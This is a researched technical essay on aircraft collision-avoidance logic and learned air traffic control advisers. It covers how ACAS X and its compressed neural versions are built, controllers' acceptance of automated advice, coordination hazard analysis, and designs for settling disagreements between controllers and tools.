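In the vertical version, Katz and colleagues explain, five quantities describe an encounter: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A table lists combinations of these quantities and gives a cost for every possible advisory in each. The designers calculate the costs by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter:

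1. The designers set a large cost for a collision and small costs for issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA.
2. The computer begins with the situations in which no time remains, and gives the collision cost to those in which the aircraft are at the same height.
3. It moves back one step in time. For each situation and each advisory, it works out how likely the possible next situations are and averages their costs.
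4. It stores these averages, notes the cheapest advisory, and moves back another step.

The probabilities come from a model in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot's reaction time varies. TCAS instead assumes a steady path and a fixed reaction time. In flight, ACAS X also allows for sensor errors. It looks up each advisory's penalty scores for several positions the aircraft might be in, weights them by probability, and selects the advisory with the lowest average score.

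Like TCAS, ACAS X has no input for an air traffic controller's instructions, but its designers test the finished table on simulated encounters that reflect how controllers intervene. They spent 15 months adjusting ACAS X between such tests, flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, and had airline pilots use it in normal operations for nine months.

#### An advisory that a person would not choose

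Katz and colleagues show that when two aircraft are flying level at the same height on a collision course, an optimised policy may wait before telling one of them to climb or descend, because it is not yet clear whether the other will end up above or below. Most people would give the instruction at once.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 10,000, an RA has a penalty of 10, and the other aircraft is equally likely to drift up or down in the next few seconds.

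- **Climb now:** if the other aircraft drifts down, the two pass safely. If it drifts up, there is a 2% chance of a collision. The expected cost is 10 + ½ × 0.02 × 10,000 = 110.
- **Wait, then move away from the drift:** the direction will be right, but the late start leaves a 0.4% chance of a collision. The expected cost is 10 + 0.004 × 10,000 = 50.

Waiting is better here and also has the lower risk of collision. If the delay left a 3% chance of collision, the penalty for waiting would be 310 and the system should order the climb at once.

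The optimised policy also issues no advisory when a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent can prevent it. Under the same penalties, an RA that cannot help incurs 10,010 and silence incurs 10,000. A pilot would still try to avoid the collision, as both commanders did in the last two seconds over Überlingen. The disagreement here comes from the penalty that the designers assigned to an alert, not from a misjudgement of the danger.

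Waiting could also reduce conflicts with air traffic control. At Überlingen, a system that waited a few seconds might have detected the Tupolev's descent and chosen directions that agreed with it. This is only a possibility, because the policy Katz and colleagues plot is a simplified three-action example, not the table that aircraft carry.

### Neural networks that reproduce the table

Engineers turned to learned versions of ACAS Xu because its tables were too large for certified aircraft computers. The full table for turns takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a reduced version needs more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the reduced table in 2.4 megabytes. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the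 outputs match a set of examples.

Two advisories often have almost the same score, so a small error can change which one ranks highest. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised the network more heavily when it underrated the best advisory or overrated another. This raised the share of turn advisories it reproduced correctly from 72–74% to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network also did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, which they attribute to its smoother output. Advice that departs from the table therefore violates the network's specification but is not always less safe.

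Some of the departures were dangerous, however. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to check whether aircraft using the networks could reach them from a safe distance. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and another aircraft flying straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

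Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 early networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of situations that needed no action, but in only 57–70% of those that needed a turn. An overall average can hide this difference. If 5% of situations needed a turn, a network that matched the tables in 60% of those and 98% of the rest would still match them in 96% of all situations.

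These results are much worse than the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported, but the two comparisons may have used different reference tables. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million situations each, while the table in the 2018 work had 120 million in all, so the networks may have learned from a different version of the tables.

Some methods can now remove the mismatches. Boniol and colleagues compress the tables with decision diagrams, which merge identical parts of the logic and reproduce every entry exactly. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) keep the neural network but add a small table of situations where it is known to be wrong. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Their networks were right in at least 97% of situations, and the table corrected the rest.

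The guarantee covers the points on the table's grid, but not necessarily the situations between them. Christensen and colleagues also worked with simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, whose tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than those of the full systems. An exact copy repeats any mistake in the original table, including a penalty the designers set badly.

### Advice for the air traffic controller

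Software on the ground has more time than TCAS, but its task is less clearly defined. It must choose which aircraft to move, whether to change its heading, speed or level, and how much distance to leave between aircraft. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that no system in operation makes these decisions for air traffic controllers. Current tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts but don't suggest how to resolve them.

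Prototypes do make suggestions, though not all of them are learned. Carvell and colleagues tested two programs. *Hawk* uses rules based on interviews with experts, while *Falcon* searches for the best set of routes and levels each time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a program that tries known solutions in order of priority, trying a descent before a climb. If none works, it alerts the air traffic controller.

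Some learned tools are trained by supervised learning to imitate air traffic controllers' past solutions. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries many actions in simulation and favours those that earn a high score, for example for keeping aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

| Method | Example | What engineers specify | What to compare doubtful advice with |
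|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | TCAS, *Hawk* | The rules | The rule that applied |
| Optimisation | ACAS X, *Falcon* | A model and costs, or goals and limits | The costs of the alternatives |
| Learning from a table | Neural versions of ACAS Xu | The table and the training method | The table |
| Learning from people | Software that imitates air traffic controllers | The examples and the training method | What people did in similar situations |
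| Learning from simulation | Software trained by reinforcement | The simulation and the score | The score and the simulated result |

Learned software can also warn people without proposing a solution. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for assistants that monitor radio calls, camera images and aircraft positions, and warn pilots, air traffic controllers or both. In the first tests, on runway conflicts, a warning took 7.7 seconds on average to appear, and speech recognition alone took 5.9 seconds. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller's second instruction came only 7 seconds after the RAs, so an assistant this slow could have helped only by detecting the conflict earlier.

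#### Instructors' verdicts on two programs

Carvell and colleagues work for NATS (the main British air navigation service), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. They gave *Hawk* and *Falcon* the kind of simulator examination that NATS gives new trainees. Each program controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor graded it, and an assessor then decided whether it was satisfactory in four areas.

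In January 2025 *Hawk* failed in all four areas: coordination, planning, controlling and safety. *Falcon* passed only in coordination, which here meant delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed. The developers revised *Hawk* after the instructors' comments, and in August it passed in every area except safety.

*Hawk* had kept all the aircraft far enough apart in that second examination, but the assessor still counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to "ensure" separation. Ensuring separation means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart without further instructions. For example, a controller may let an aircraft climb only to 1,000 feet below another one, which is safe even if the radio then fails. Letting it climb through the other's level and planning to turn it later may work just as well on most days, but depends on a second instruction arriving in time. *Falcon* had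 the same weakness in January. An instructor can therefore be right to object to advice even if following it leads to no loss of separation.

Instructors also differ among themselves. In a separate test, at least seven of them graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some by human trainees and some by software. Agreement between their rankings was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They were about as consistent when grading software as when grading people, so the low marks for safety do not seem to come from confusion about how to judge software.

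### Air traffic controllers who rejected their own solutions

A person who rejects a program's advice may be reacting to the solution or to the fact that it comes from a machine. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment that partly separated these two reasons by using "automated" advice that was a recording of what an air traffic controller had done earlier.

Sixteen experienced air traffic controllers first resolved a series of conflicts by hand. They saw each scenario four times, rotated so that they wouldn't recognise it. Two weeks later they used what they believed was a new automated aid. Half of its suggestions repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half came from a colleague who had resolved it differently but safely. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

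Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. All the advice worked, so these differences reflect how well it matched each controller's habits, not how safe it was.

The participants nevertheless rejected their own solutions 64 times out of 256 (61 according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project). They told the researchers afterwards that they had not recognised any of the solutions as their own.

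Participants accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy traffic scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure. Acceptance is therefore a questionable measure of quality, since a tired or overloaded person may accept bad advice just as readily. The experiment could not test this because it contained no bad advice.

The simulation was also simpler than real work. All aircraft stayed at one level, there was no wind, and traffic moved at four times normal speed. Even so, participants needed about as much time to decide as TCAS allows a pilot to begin a manoeuvre. An air traffic controller with several minutes to act has time for this, unlike a crew responding to an RA.

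#### Three possible explanations

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to find out why people had rejected their own solutions. They tested 14 Swedish participants, nine of them trainees, in three ways.

They first examined whether people resolve the same conflict consistently. Each participant was shown the same conflict between two crossing aircraft four times. Ten of the 14 were consistent by at least one of four definitions, such as always making the aircraft they moved pass behind the other. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A recording of one solution may therefore match a person's general approach but not the details they would choose on another day.

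Participants' stated preferences also did not always match their behavior. Seven participants consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, but when the researchers later asked how they would prefer to resolve the conflict, none of them chose this solution and four chose the opposite one.

In the second test, the researchers examined whether people distrust machines by giving five experienced air traffic controllers advice attributed either to a colleague or to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the two sources. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

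The nine trainees used two versions of the display to test whether a clearer one would help. One showed which headings were blocked at the aircraft's present speed, and the other showed this for all speeds at once. They found the second easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted advice.

| Participants | Source of the advice | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced air traffic controllers | Their own earlier solutions | 75.0% of 256 |
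| 16 experienced air traffic controllers | A colleague's solutions | 56.6% of 256 |
| 9 trainees | Solutions in their own style | 77.8% of 18 |
| 9 trainees | A colleague's solutions | 66.7% of 18 |
| 5 experienced air traffic controllers | Both kinds | 95% of 20 |

The trainees differed in the same direction as in the first experiment, but the difference amounts to two suggestions and could easily be due to chance. Inconsistency is the best-supported explanation for the rejections, though the data on distrust are too few to rule out distrust as a cause.

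### Advice fitted to the individual

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues moved from recordings to machine learning. They recruited 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and used the data of 32. Each participant first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they supervised a program that handled routine traffic and suggested how to resolve conflicts. They saw three kinds of advice:

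- personal advice, based on the participant's own solutions;
- group advice, from a neural network trained on everyone's solutions;
- optimised advice, from reinforcement learning that ignored people's preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation.

The researchers built the personal advice from patterns they found in each participant's solutions rather than training a network, because thirty-six conflicts per person were too few to train a reliable one. The results therefore show how people respond to advice in their own style, but not whether software can learn that style.

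The results differed between countries and scenarios. In one Italian scenario, participants agreed most with the optimised advice. In one of the two Swedish scenarios, participants preferred personal and optimised advice to group advice, and in the other they liked the optimised advice least.

Much of the difference seems to come from how far apart the optimised advice kept aircraft. The Italian version came early and left about 7 nautical miles between them, while the Swedish version came late and left more than 10. Air traffic controllers who usually kept aircraft about that far apart generally responded better, and the others tended to change the heading to get the distance they preferred.

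These changes do not appear to have made the solutions unsafe, and most of the disagreement was about how much extra room to leave. In one Swedish scenario, the advice left 10.5 miles between the aircraft. Participants whose habits differed most from the advice reduced that distance by a median of 3.24 miles when they had a full explanation, which still left about 7.3 miles, well above the 5-mile minimum that normally applied at Zurich.

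#### The effect of explanations

The researchers also varied how much the display explained. The simplest version showed only the recommended heading. Another added a diagram of the blocked headings, and the fullest also stated in words how far apart the aircraft would pass.

More explanation did not increase acceptance overall, and some results suggested that it reduced acceptance. People who liked the planned distance generally responded as well as before or better. Those who preferred another distance could now see the difference, and they tended to accept fewer advisories and change more of them.

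This is arguably what an explanation should do, since one that raised acceptance of all advice would also raise acceptance of bad advice. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should judge explanations by whether people understand the advice well enough to decide, even if they then reject it.

Personalisation carries the opposite risk. Westin warned in his thesis that people may trust advice because it looks familiar, regardless of how reliable the system is. The follow-up study proposed introducing a tool that gives advice in the person's own style, then gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows. Such a tool might teach people useful new methods, but it would also make them less likely to object while its advice was changing, and their objections are one of the few ways to discover that it has changed for the worse.

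### What a disagreement indicates

A controller's disagreement with a tool is, alone, weak evidence that the tool's advice is unsafe. Participants in the first experiment rejected 43.4% of their colleagues' solutions, all of which were safe. For illustration, if 1% of a tool's advice were unsafe, and air traffic controllers rejected all of the unsafe advice and 43.4% of the rest, then out of 10,000 suggestions they would reject 100 unsafe ones and about 4,300 safe ones. Only 2.3% of the rejected suggestions would be unsafe. If the tool used the controllers' own style and they rejected 25% of the safe advice, that share would rise only to 3.9%.

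The details of the disagreement are more informative:

| What happens | Most likely meaning | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network recommends something other than its source table | Tool error in reproducing the table, though not always less safe | Look up the situation in the table |
| The advice works only if somebody gives another instruction later | Tool error, even if the aircraft stay apart | Project the paths with no further instructions |
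| The advice uses a wrong level or leaves out an aircraft | Tool error caused by its data | Compare the data with radar and with the levels that crews have selected |
| The person overlooks an aircraft or addresses the wrong one | Human error | Compare the instruction with the traffic on the screen |
| The solutions use different aircraft, directions or distances, but both keep the aircraft apart without further help | Two safe solutions | Project both sets of paths |
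| The person rejects a solution that they have used before | Usually inconsistency or a change of preference | Ask what has changed since |

Software could miss a conflict if it relied on a wrong entry, such as the one that preceded the Swiss near-collision of 2011. In that case, it would have predicted that the Airbus would level off above the other aircraft, and a person who had heard the actual clearance would have been right to disagree. At Yaizu, however, the trainee made the error by addressing the wrong aircraft.

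Projecting both solutions will not settle every case. If the tool and the checking program use the same wrong level, for example, both will classify the advice as safe. The check needs a separate source of information, such as the level the aircraft transmits. Even if each solution is safe, the aircraft stay safe only if everyone carries out the same one.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight and applies it to air traffic control, suggests looking for patterns over time. Air traffic controllers would watch for false alerts, implausible predictions and advice that does not fit local airspace or normal pilot behaviour. They would also consider the tool's recent record and their own workload and confidence. Similar rejections by several people are stronger evidence of a fault than one person's objection, particularly if they give the same reason.

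### Authority and the right to override

The aviation rules are clearest for advice in the cockpit, where an RA takes precedence over an air traffic controller's instruction. Katz and colleagues note that in the United States the FAA sets this out in an advisory circular for pilots and an order for air traffic controllers. The same rule applies to RAs from ACAS Xa, although a computer calculated them by optimisation.

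Simulations indicate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and follow their resolution advisories.

For learned systems, regulators have so far concentrated on whether the software is reliable. Both the FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, have issued initial guidance. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's concept paper requires developers to show that training produced a representative model, set measurable limits on its errors in new situations, and demonstrate stable behaviour across all the conditions in which it will operate, including rare ones, not just in a tested sample. These objectives do not settle whether the system or the air traffic controller should prevail when they disagree, because a system could meet all of them and still recommend something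 the controller does not want to do.

British practice is also unfinished. Carvell and colleagues based their examination on 39 objectives from air traffic controllers' legally required training, but left out radio communication and human factors. They still plan to discuss a formal framework for approving such programs with the regulator.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which is not a regulation, proposes a simple division of authority. An air traffic controller could accept the system's advice, change it or replace it. Supervisors would decide whether to switch the system on or off, and existing logs would record what people did.

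The right to override also depends on what happens when a person does nothing. In Westin's experiment, the software either carried out its advice only if the participant accepted it within 15 seconds, or carried it out unless the participant rejected it in that time. He found no difference between the two arrangements, but his participants were watching the screen and nearly always answered in time. The air traffic controller at Zurich was moving between two workstations. Under the second arrangement, software could have carried out a manoeuvre while he was at the other workstation, before he knew about the advice.

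## Analysing coordination between an air traffic controller and a learned adviser

An air traffic controller and a learned tool can each find a safe solution to the same conflict, but the aircraft may still lose separation if their crews follow parts of both. An analyst using STPA can describe this danger by including one decision-maker's instruction in the context for the other's. Standard STPA gives little help in finding all such cases. Two extensions, from doctoral theses that Leveson supervised at MIT, address this gap.

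### STPA-Coordination

Kip Johnson (2017) argued in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* that when decision-makers depend on one another, safety comes partly from how they coordinate, and that existing methods gave only limited guidance for examining this. (He is not the Chris Johnson who reviewed the BFU's report.) Leveson had already devoted a section of her 2011 book to coordination. Analysts can use her distinction between boundary and overlap areas to find where trouble is likely, but once they have found an overlap, they still have to work out how coordination there could break down.

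Kip Johnson's thesis provides a framework for analysing coordination and builds it into both STAMP methods, as STPA-Coordination and CAST-Coordination. Both use a guide that lists four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs.

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, mention authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding among the elements. They apply the method in four steps:

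1. Define the losses and the hazards that involve coordination.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, going through the nine elements.
4. Work out loss scenarios in which coordination fails, and turn them into constraints on the design.

The Überlingen collision can illustrate how an element leads to a scenario. The unsafe control action is the air traffic controller's second instruction to the Tupolev to descend, which he gave while the Boeing was descending in response to a resolution advisory (RA).

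| Element | Flaw to look for | Scenario at Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The parties disagree about whose order counts | The Tupolev's manual gives air traffic control priority but forbids manoeuvres against an RA |
| Communication | An order does not reach the other decision-maker in time | The Boeing's crew report their RA 23 seconds after it begins |
| Feedback | One decision-maker cannot see the effect of the other's order | The Boeing's descent appears on radar 28 seconds after the RA |
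| Predictability | One decision-maker cannot foresee the other's next action | The air traffic controller has no reason to expect the Boeing to leave its level |
| Common understanding | The parties have different pictures of the situation | Both crews know about the RAs, but the air traffic controller does not |

The communication row suggests automatic reporting of RAs as a constraint, while the authority row suggests a precedence rule. The Tupolev's crew had received both orders and still did not know which to follow, so an analyst who considered only communication would miss the need for a precedence rule. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, warning that coordination is not the same as communication.

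#### What analysts have found with it

Kip Johnson tried the method on plans to fly unmanned aircraft alongside military and civil traffic, and found dangerous scenarios and recommendations that were not in the official functional hazard analysis. He also used CAST-Coordination to analyse a 2003 friendly-fire accident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq, and again found influences and remedies beyond those in the government's reports. These comparisons are a weak test of the extension, since a method designed to find coordination flaws should find more of them than one that is not. Comparing it with plain STPA would be more useful.

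Most later applications concern military aircraft. In *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, Pennington (2024) analysed a "loyal wingman", an AI-controlled aircraft that flies with human pilots. She identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors and reduced them to 83 points for designers to consider. Building the model took 54 hours, according to slides by Pennington and colleagues, and the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system than the first. The research also led to a journal article, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025).

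Matarazzo (2025), in *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, derived 139 design constraints for a team of autonomous satellites. She examined "vertical" coordination, which is between decision-makers at different levels of the control structure. An air traffic controller who supervises a tool coordinates vertically with it, but if the tool can also send orders to crews, the controller and the tool direct the aircraft in parallel.

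The method produces plenty of material, but counts like these do not measure how much of it analysts would have missed without the method or how many of the scenarios matter.

Stensrud and colleagues provide evidence closer to real operations. They applied the method to observations from a five-day Norwegian course in which operators controlled up to three drones, focusing on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was a command or a colleague's suggestion, especially when exchanging roles. Alerts such as "new detection" occasionally overwhelmed them, so they missed cues or responded late. They were also unsure which sensor the drones would favour and how long a drone would continue a task, although the automatic fallback procedures worked reliably.

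These problems would also matter in air traffic control. A controller has to know whether a line of text from a tool is a suggestion or an order that has already gone to a crew. Stensrud and colleagues say the method was more complete than ad hoc analysis could be, but they did not have a second team analyse the same sessions with another method. Experienced instructors might have noticed the same problems without using the method.

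### Listing unsafe combinations

STPA-Teaming, the other extension, starts from orders that are dangerous in combination. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, described nine ways decision-makers work together, such as sharing authority, transferring it or closing a control loop for one another. They then looked for these in 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, including those between aircraft with ACAS X. Designs not yet in service showed more of the nine than systems already in use, though the sample was not representative.

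In standard STPA, an analyst examines one order by one decision-maker at a time. Kopeikin and colleagues instead list combinations of orders. If two decision-makers can each give or withhold two orders, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations to check, plus eight combinations of timing, such as one decision-maker starting an order before the other ends theirs. Three decision-makers with four orders each would have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations before counting timing, so the researchers wrote an algorithm that groups similar cases and automates part of the search.

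*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) applied the full method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a later analyst has more time and knows what others have already found. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) used both STPA and STPA-Teaming on laser links between aircraft, and identified coordination flaws as well as failures of single components.

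The evidence so far supports using the extensions as checklists that make it harder to overlook a combination. Testing whether they help an analyst find more than careful use of plain STPA would require separate teams to analyse the same system.

### A worked example

The following example is invented and is not based on any published analysis. A northbound and a westbound aircraft are both at FL 360 on crossing paths, and FL 350 is free. An en-route air traffic controller, who handles aircraft in cruise, plans to send the northbound aircraft down to FL 350. A learned tool, trained in simulation to keep aircraft apart while using little extra fuel, recommends sending the westbound aircraft down instead, because that aircraft has to descend soon anyway.

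Either solution leaves 1,000 feet between the aircraft. If both crews descend, the aircraft are at the same altitude again, as happened at Überlingen.

Suppose that the tool can also send orders straight to a crew by data link, a text channel between the ground and the cockpit. The air traffic controller and the tool can then each send down the northbound aircraft, the westbound aircraft, both or neither. The 16 combinations divide as follows:

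- In six, exactly one aircraft descends, and the conflict is solved.
- In one, nobody gives an order, and the aircraft stay on course to meet.
- In seven, at least one decision-maker sends both aircraft down, which is a mistake even without the other's order.
- In two, the air traffic controller sends one aircraft down and the tool sends the other.

Only the last two are dangerous entirely because they combine orders that are safe on their own. Testing the tool alone or examining the air traffic controller alone would not reveal them. Plain STPA can include them if the analyst thinks of the right context, but a list of combinations makes them hard to miss.

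| Decision-maker | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Gives no instruction while both aircraft remain at FL 360 |
| Air traffic controller | Sends the northbound aircraft down after the tool has sent the westbound one down |
| Air traffic controller | Approves the tool's advice when too little time remains to gain 1,000 feet |
| Air traffic controller | Stops the northbound aircraft's descent before it reaches FL 350 |
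| Tool | Gives no advice because its data contain a wrong level for one aircraft |
| Tool | Sends the westbound aircraft down while the northbound one is descending on a spoken instruction |
| Tool | Sends an order to climb or descend just before an RA or during one |
| Tool | Keeps its advice on the screen after the air traffic controller has solved the conflict differently |
| Both together | Send different aircraft down |
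| Both together | Leave the conflict to each other |
| Both together | Cancel their own orders at the same moment, each in favour of the other's |

In the last case, the controller and the tool both give way, and the conflict returns. Two TCAS units have a tie-break for such cases, but an air traffic controller and a tool have one only if somebody designs it.

#### Gaps in the process models

The tool's process model contains radar tracks and whatever people have typed into the system. It includes a spoken instruction only once the air traffic controller enters it or speech recognition captures it. Until then, the tool will predict that the northbound aircraft will stay level and will keep recommending a descent for the westbound one.

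The air traffic controller can see the adviser's recommendation, but may not be able to see whether it has been sent to the aircraft. He may think it has been sent when it is still waiting for his approval, and so do nothing about the conflict. He may also give his own instruction without realising that the adviser's has already been sent.

The air traffic controller and the learned adviser also have difficulty predicting each other. A learned policy has no written rule the controller could use to work out when its advice will change. A tool that imitates past decisions has difficulty predicting people because they do not always resolve the same conflict in the same way, as Westin's follow-up experiments showed.

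The crews cannot notice the contradiction because data link shows each crew only its own instruction. On a shared radio frequency, one crew can in principle hear the other's instruction, as the Boeing's commander might have done.

### The Überlingen intervals as a time budget

An air traffic controller and a tool can settle a disagreement only while there is time to act on the result. The Überlingen timeline gives a realistic estimate of that time for two airliners crossing at right angles at the same level.

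| Seconds before collision | Event | Consequence for the example |
|---|---|---|
| About 150 | The visual conflict alert would have appeared | The air traffic controller and the tool can compare solutions |
| 103 | Latest instruction that would have kept the required separation at a normal rate of descent | Last chance for an ordinary correction |
| 78 | Latest instruction to which TCAS adapted in the NASA simulation | A later order to climb or descend may contradict an RA |
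| 43 | The air traffic controller began his first instruction | An order now is likely to overlap with TCAS |
| 36 | TCAS issued the RAs | Crews must follow TCAS |

The 78-second mark is the least certain. In three of Clancey and colleagues' runs, the controller's instruction came 42 to 70 seconds before the RA, and TCAS chose a direction that agreed with it. When the instruction came 4 to 13 seconds before the RA, TCAS issued the Boeing a descend advisory, although the controller had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Adding 42 seconds to the 36 between the RA and the collision gives a cautious limit of 78. The true limit may be later, because no run had an instruction between 13 and 42 seconds before the RA.

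About 47 seconds separate the alert from the last ordinary correction. Westin's participants had up to 15 seconds to consider each suggestion, so three suggestions could take 45 seconds. Participants usually needed only 5 or 6 seconds, but they were watching the screen. The air traffic controller at Zurich was moving between two workstations, so he might not have seen the first suggestion for much of the 47 seconds.

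A tool that detects conflicts several minutes ahead would leave more time to respond. The Überlingen intervals are more relevant to conflicts that arise late, for example when an aircraft fails to level off, or that everyone has overlooked.

### Four ways to settle the disagreement

#### The air traffic controller prevails

In the simplest design, the tool only advises, and the air traffic controller gives the crews every order. This rules out the two cases in which the tool and the controller send different aircraft down. If he rejects the advice, he has the rest of the 47 seconds to give his own instruction.

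This design does not help if the controller fails to act. At Zurich, a recommendation on a screen the controller was not watching would have helped no more than the missing visual alert. A controller's mistakes, such as the order to the wrong aircraft at Yaizu, also go uncorrected unless the tool checks the controller's instructions as well as proposing its own.

IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies*, note that greater autonomy often adds new supervision and coordination demands instead of reducing workload. An air traffic controller may have to judge the learned adviser's solution, compare it with his own and work out why they differ, all when he has the least time.

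#### The tool prevails below a time limit

Designers could let the tool take over when an ordinary correction is about to become impossible. With a limit at 103 seconds, the tool could act if the air traffic controller has overlooked a conflict. But it should not start a climb or descent after the 78-second mark, because TCAS might then choose a contradictory direction. The tool therefore has 25 seconds to act, or about two updates of Zurich's radar.

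A later limit would be worse. If the tool took over at 50 seconds, its order would arrive 14 seconds before the RAs, close to the period in which the simulated instructions led to collisions. The order would then add to the conflicting instructions that caused the accident.

The transfer of authority is also a hazard. An instruction takes about eight seconds to speak, so one that begins three seconds before the limit ends five seconds after it. Designers have to decide whether that instruction is still valid, and the air traffic controller and the tool have to follow the same rule. They also have to use the same estimate of the time to a collision. That estimate changes whenever an aircraft turns or changes speed, so authority could pass to the tool, return to the controller and pass to the tool again within a few radar updates. A workable rule would make the transfer final until the aircraft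 have passed each other.

The 78-second limit does not apply to turns, because TCAS II issues only vertical RAs and a turn cannot directly oppose one. However, a turn may take longer to create enough distance, and it adds to the crew's work just before they may have to fly an RA.

#### All orders pass through one channel

A third possibility is software that holds every order before it reaches a crew and lets through only one solution for each conflict. If the air traffic controller's order for the northbound aircraft arrives first, the software blocks the learned adviser's order for the westbound aircraft until the controller cancels his own.

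This works for data link but much less well for speech. In Garib and colleagues' tests of a spoken-warning system, speech recognition alone took 5.9 seconds on average. By then a crew has heard most of an eight-second instruction and may already be acting on it, as the Tupolev's crew were. The channel would have to replace the radio for these orders to block a dangerous instruction reliably, and controllers would then lose their fastest way to speak to a crew in an emergency.

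If controllers still spoke their instructions and typed them in separately, the two versions could differ. They did before the Swiss near-collision of 2011, when a channel that relied on the typed entry would have protected the wrong solution.

A channel that accepts only the first order to arrive can admit a wrong order and block the right one. This prevents contradictory orders but leaves the conflict between the aircraft unresolved. The channel also has no effect on resolution advisories (RAs), which go from TCAS to the crew inside the aircraft.

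#### The tool replans around the air traffic controller's order

In the fourth design, the tool treats the air traffic controller's instruction as fixed and changes its solution to fit. Once he instructs the northbound aircraft to descend, the tool withdraws its advice about the westbound one and checks that FL 350 is free. TCAS did something similar in the simulation runs with an early instruction, when it detected the Tupolev's descent and advised the Boeing to climb.

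The benefit depends on how soon the tool receives the order. If it relied on a radar like Zurich's, the delay might be as long as the 28 seconds between the Boeing's RA and the first sign of its descent on the screen, which is more than half of the 47 seconds. Speech recognition or direct entry would leave much more time.

Constant replanning can become a hazard. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Elias Johnson, Kopeikin and Leveson, 2021) applies STPA to an operator who approves or rejects plans that software makes for a fleet. In an example that Kopeikin and colleagues take from that analysis, the operator approves a plan so late that it no longer suits the mission. One possible cause is that the software updates its plans too often, so the operator is constantly reviewing them.

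In the worked example, the tool might recommend a descent for the westbound aircraft, then a turn, then another level, while the air traffic controller is still reading the first suggestion. He could then approve advice that the tool has just replaced. The tool should therefore keep a recommendation unchanged while it remains safe, even if it finds a slightly better one. An approval should apply only to the version the air traffic controller saw.

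A tool that adapts to every instruction may also hide the air traffic controller's mistakes. If an instruction creates a new conflict with a third aircraft, the tool can often resolve it by moving that aircraft. The controller still needs to learn what happened, or he may give the same instruction another day when the tool can't resolve the conflict.

#### Comparing the designs

| Design | Both aircraft sent down | Nobody acts | Air traffic controller's order is wrong | Tool's order is wrong |
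|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller prevails | Cannot result from two separate orders | Possible | Stands unless he corrects it | He can reject it |
| Tool prevails below a time limit | Possible around the limit | The tool acts | The tool can correct it after the limit, but may contradict an order the crew are following | Stands after the limit |
| One channel | Blocked if the channel receives both orders before the crews do | Possible | May block the right order | May block the right order |
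| Tool replans | Avoided once the tool has the air traffic controller's order | Possible | The tool may compensate | He can reject it |

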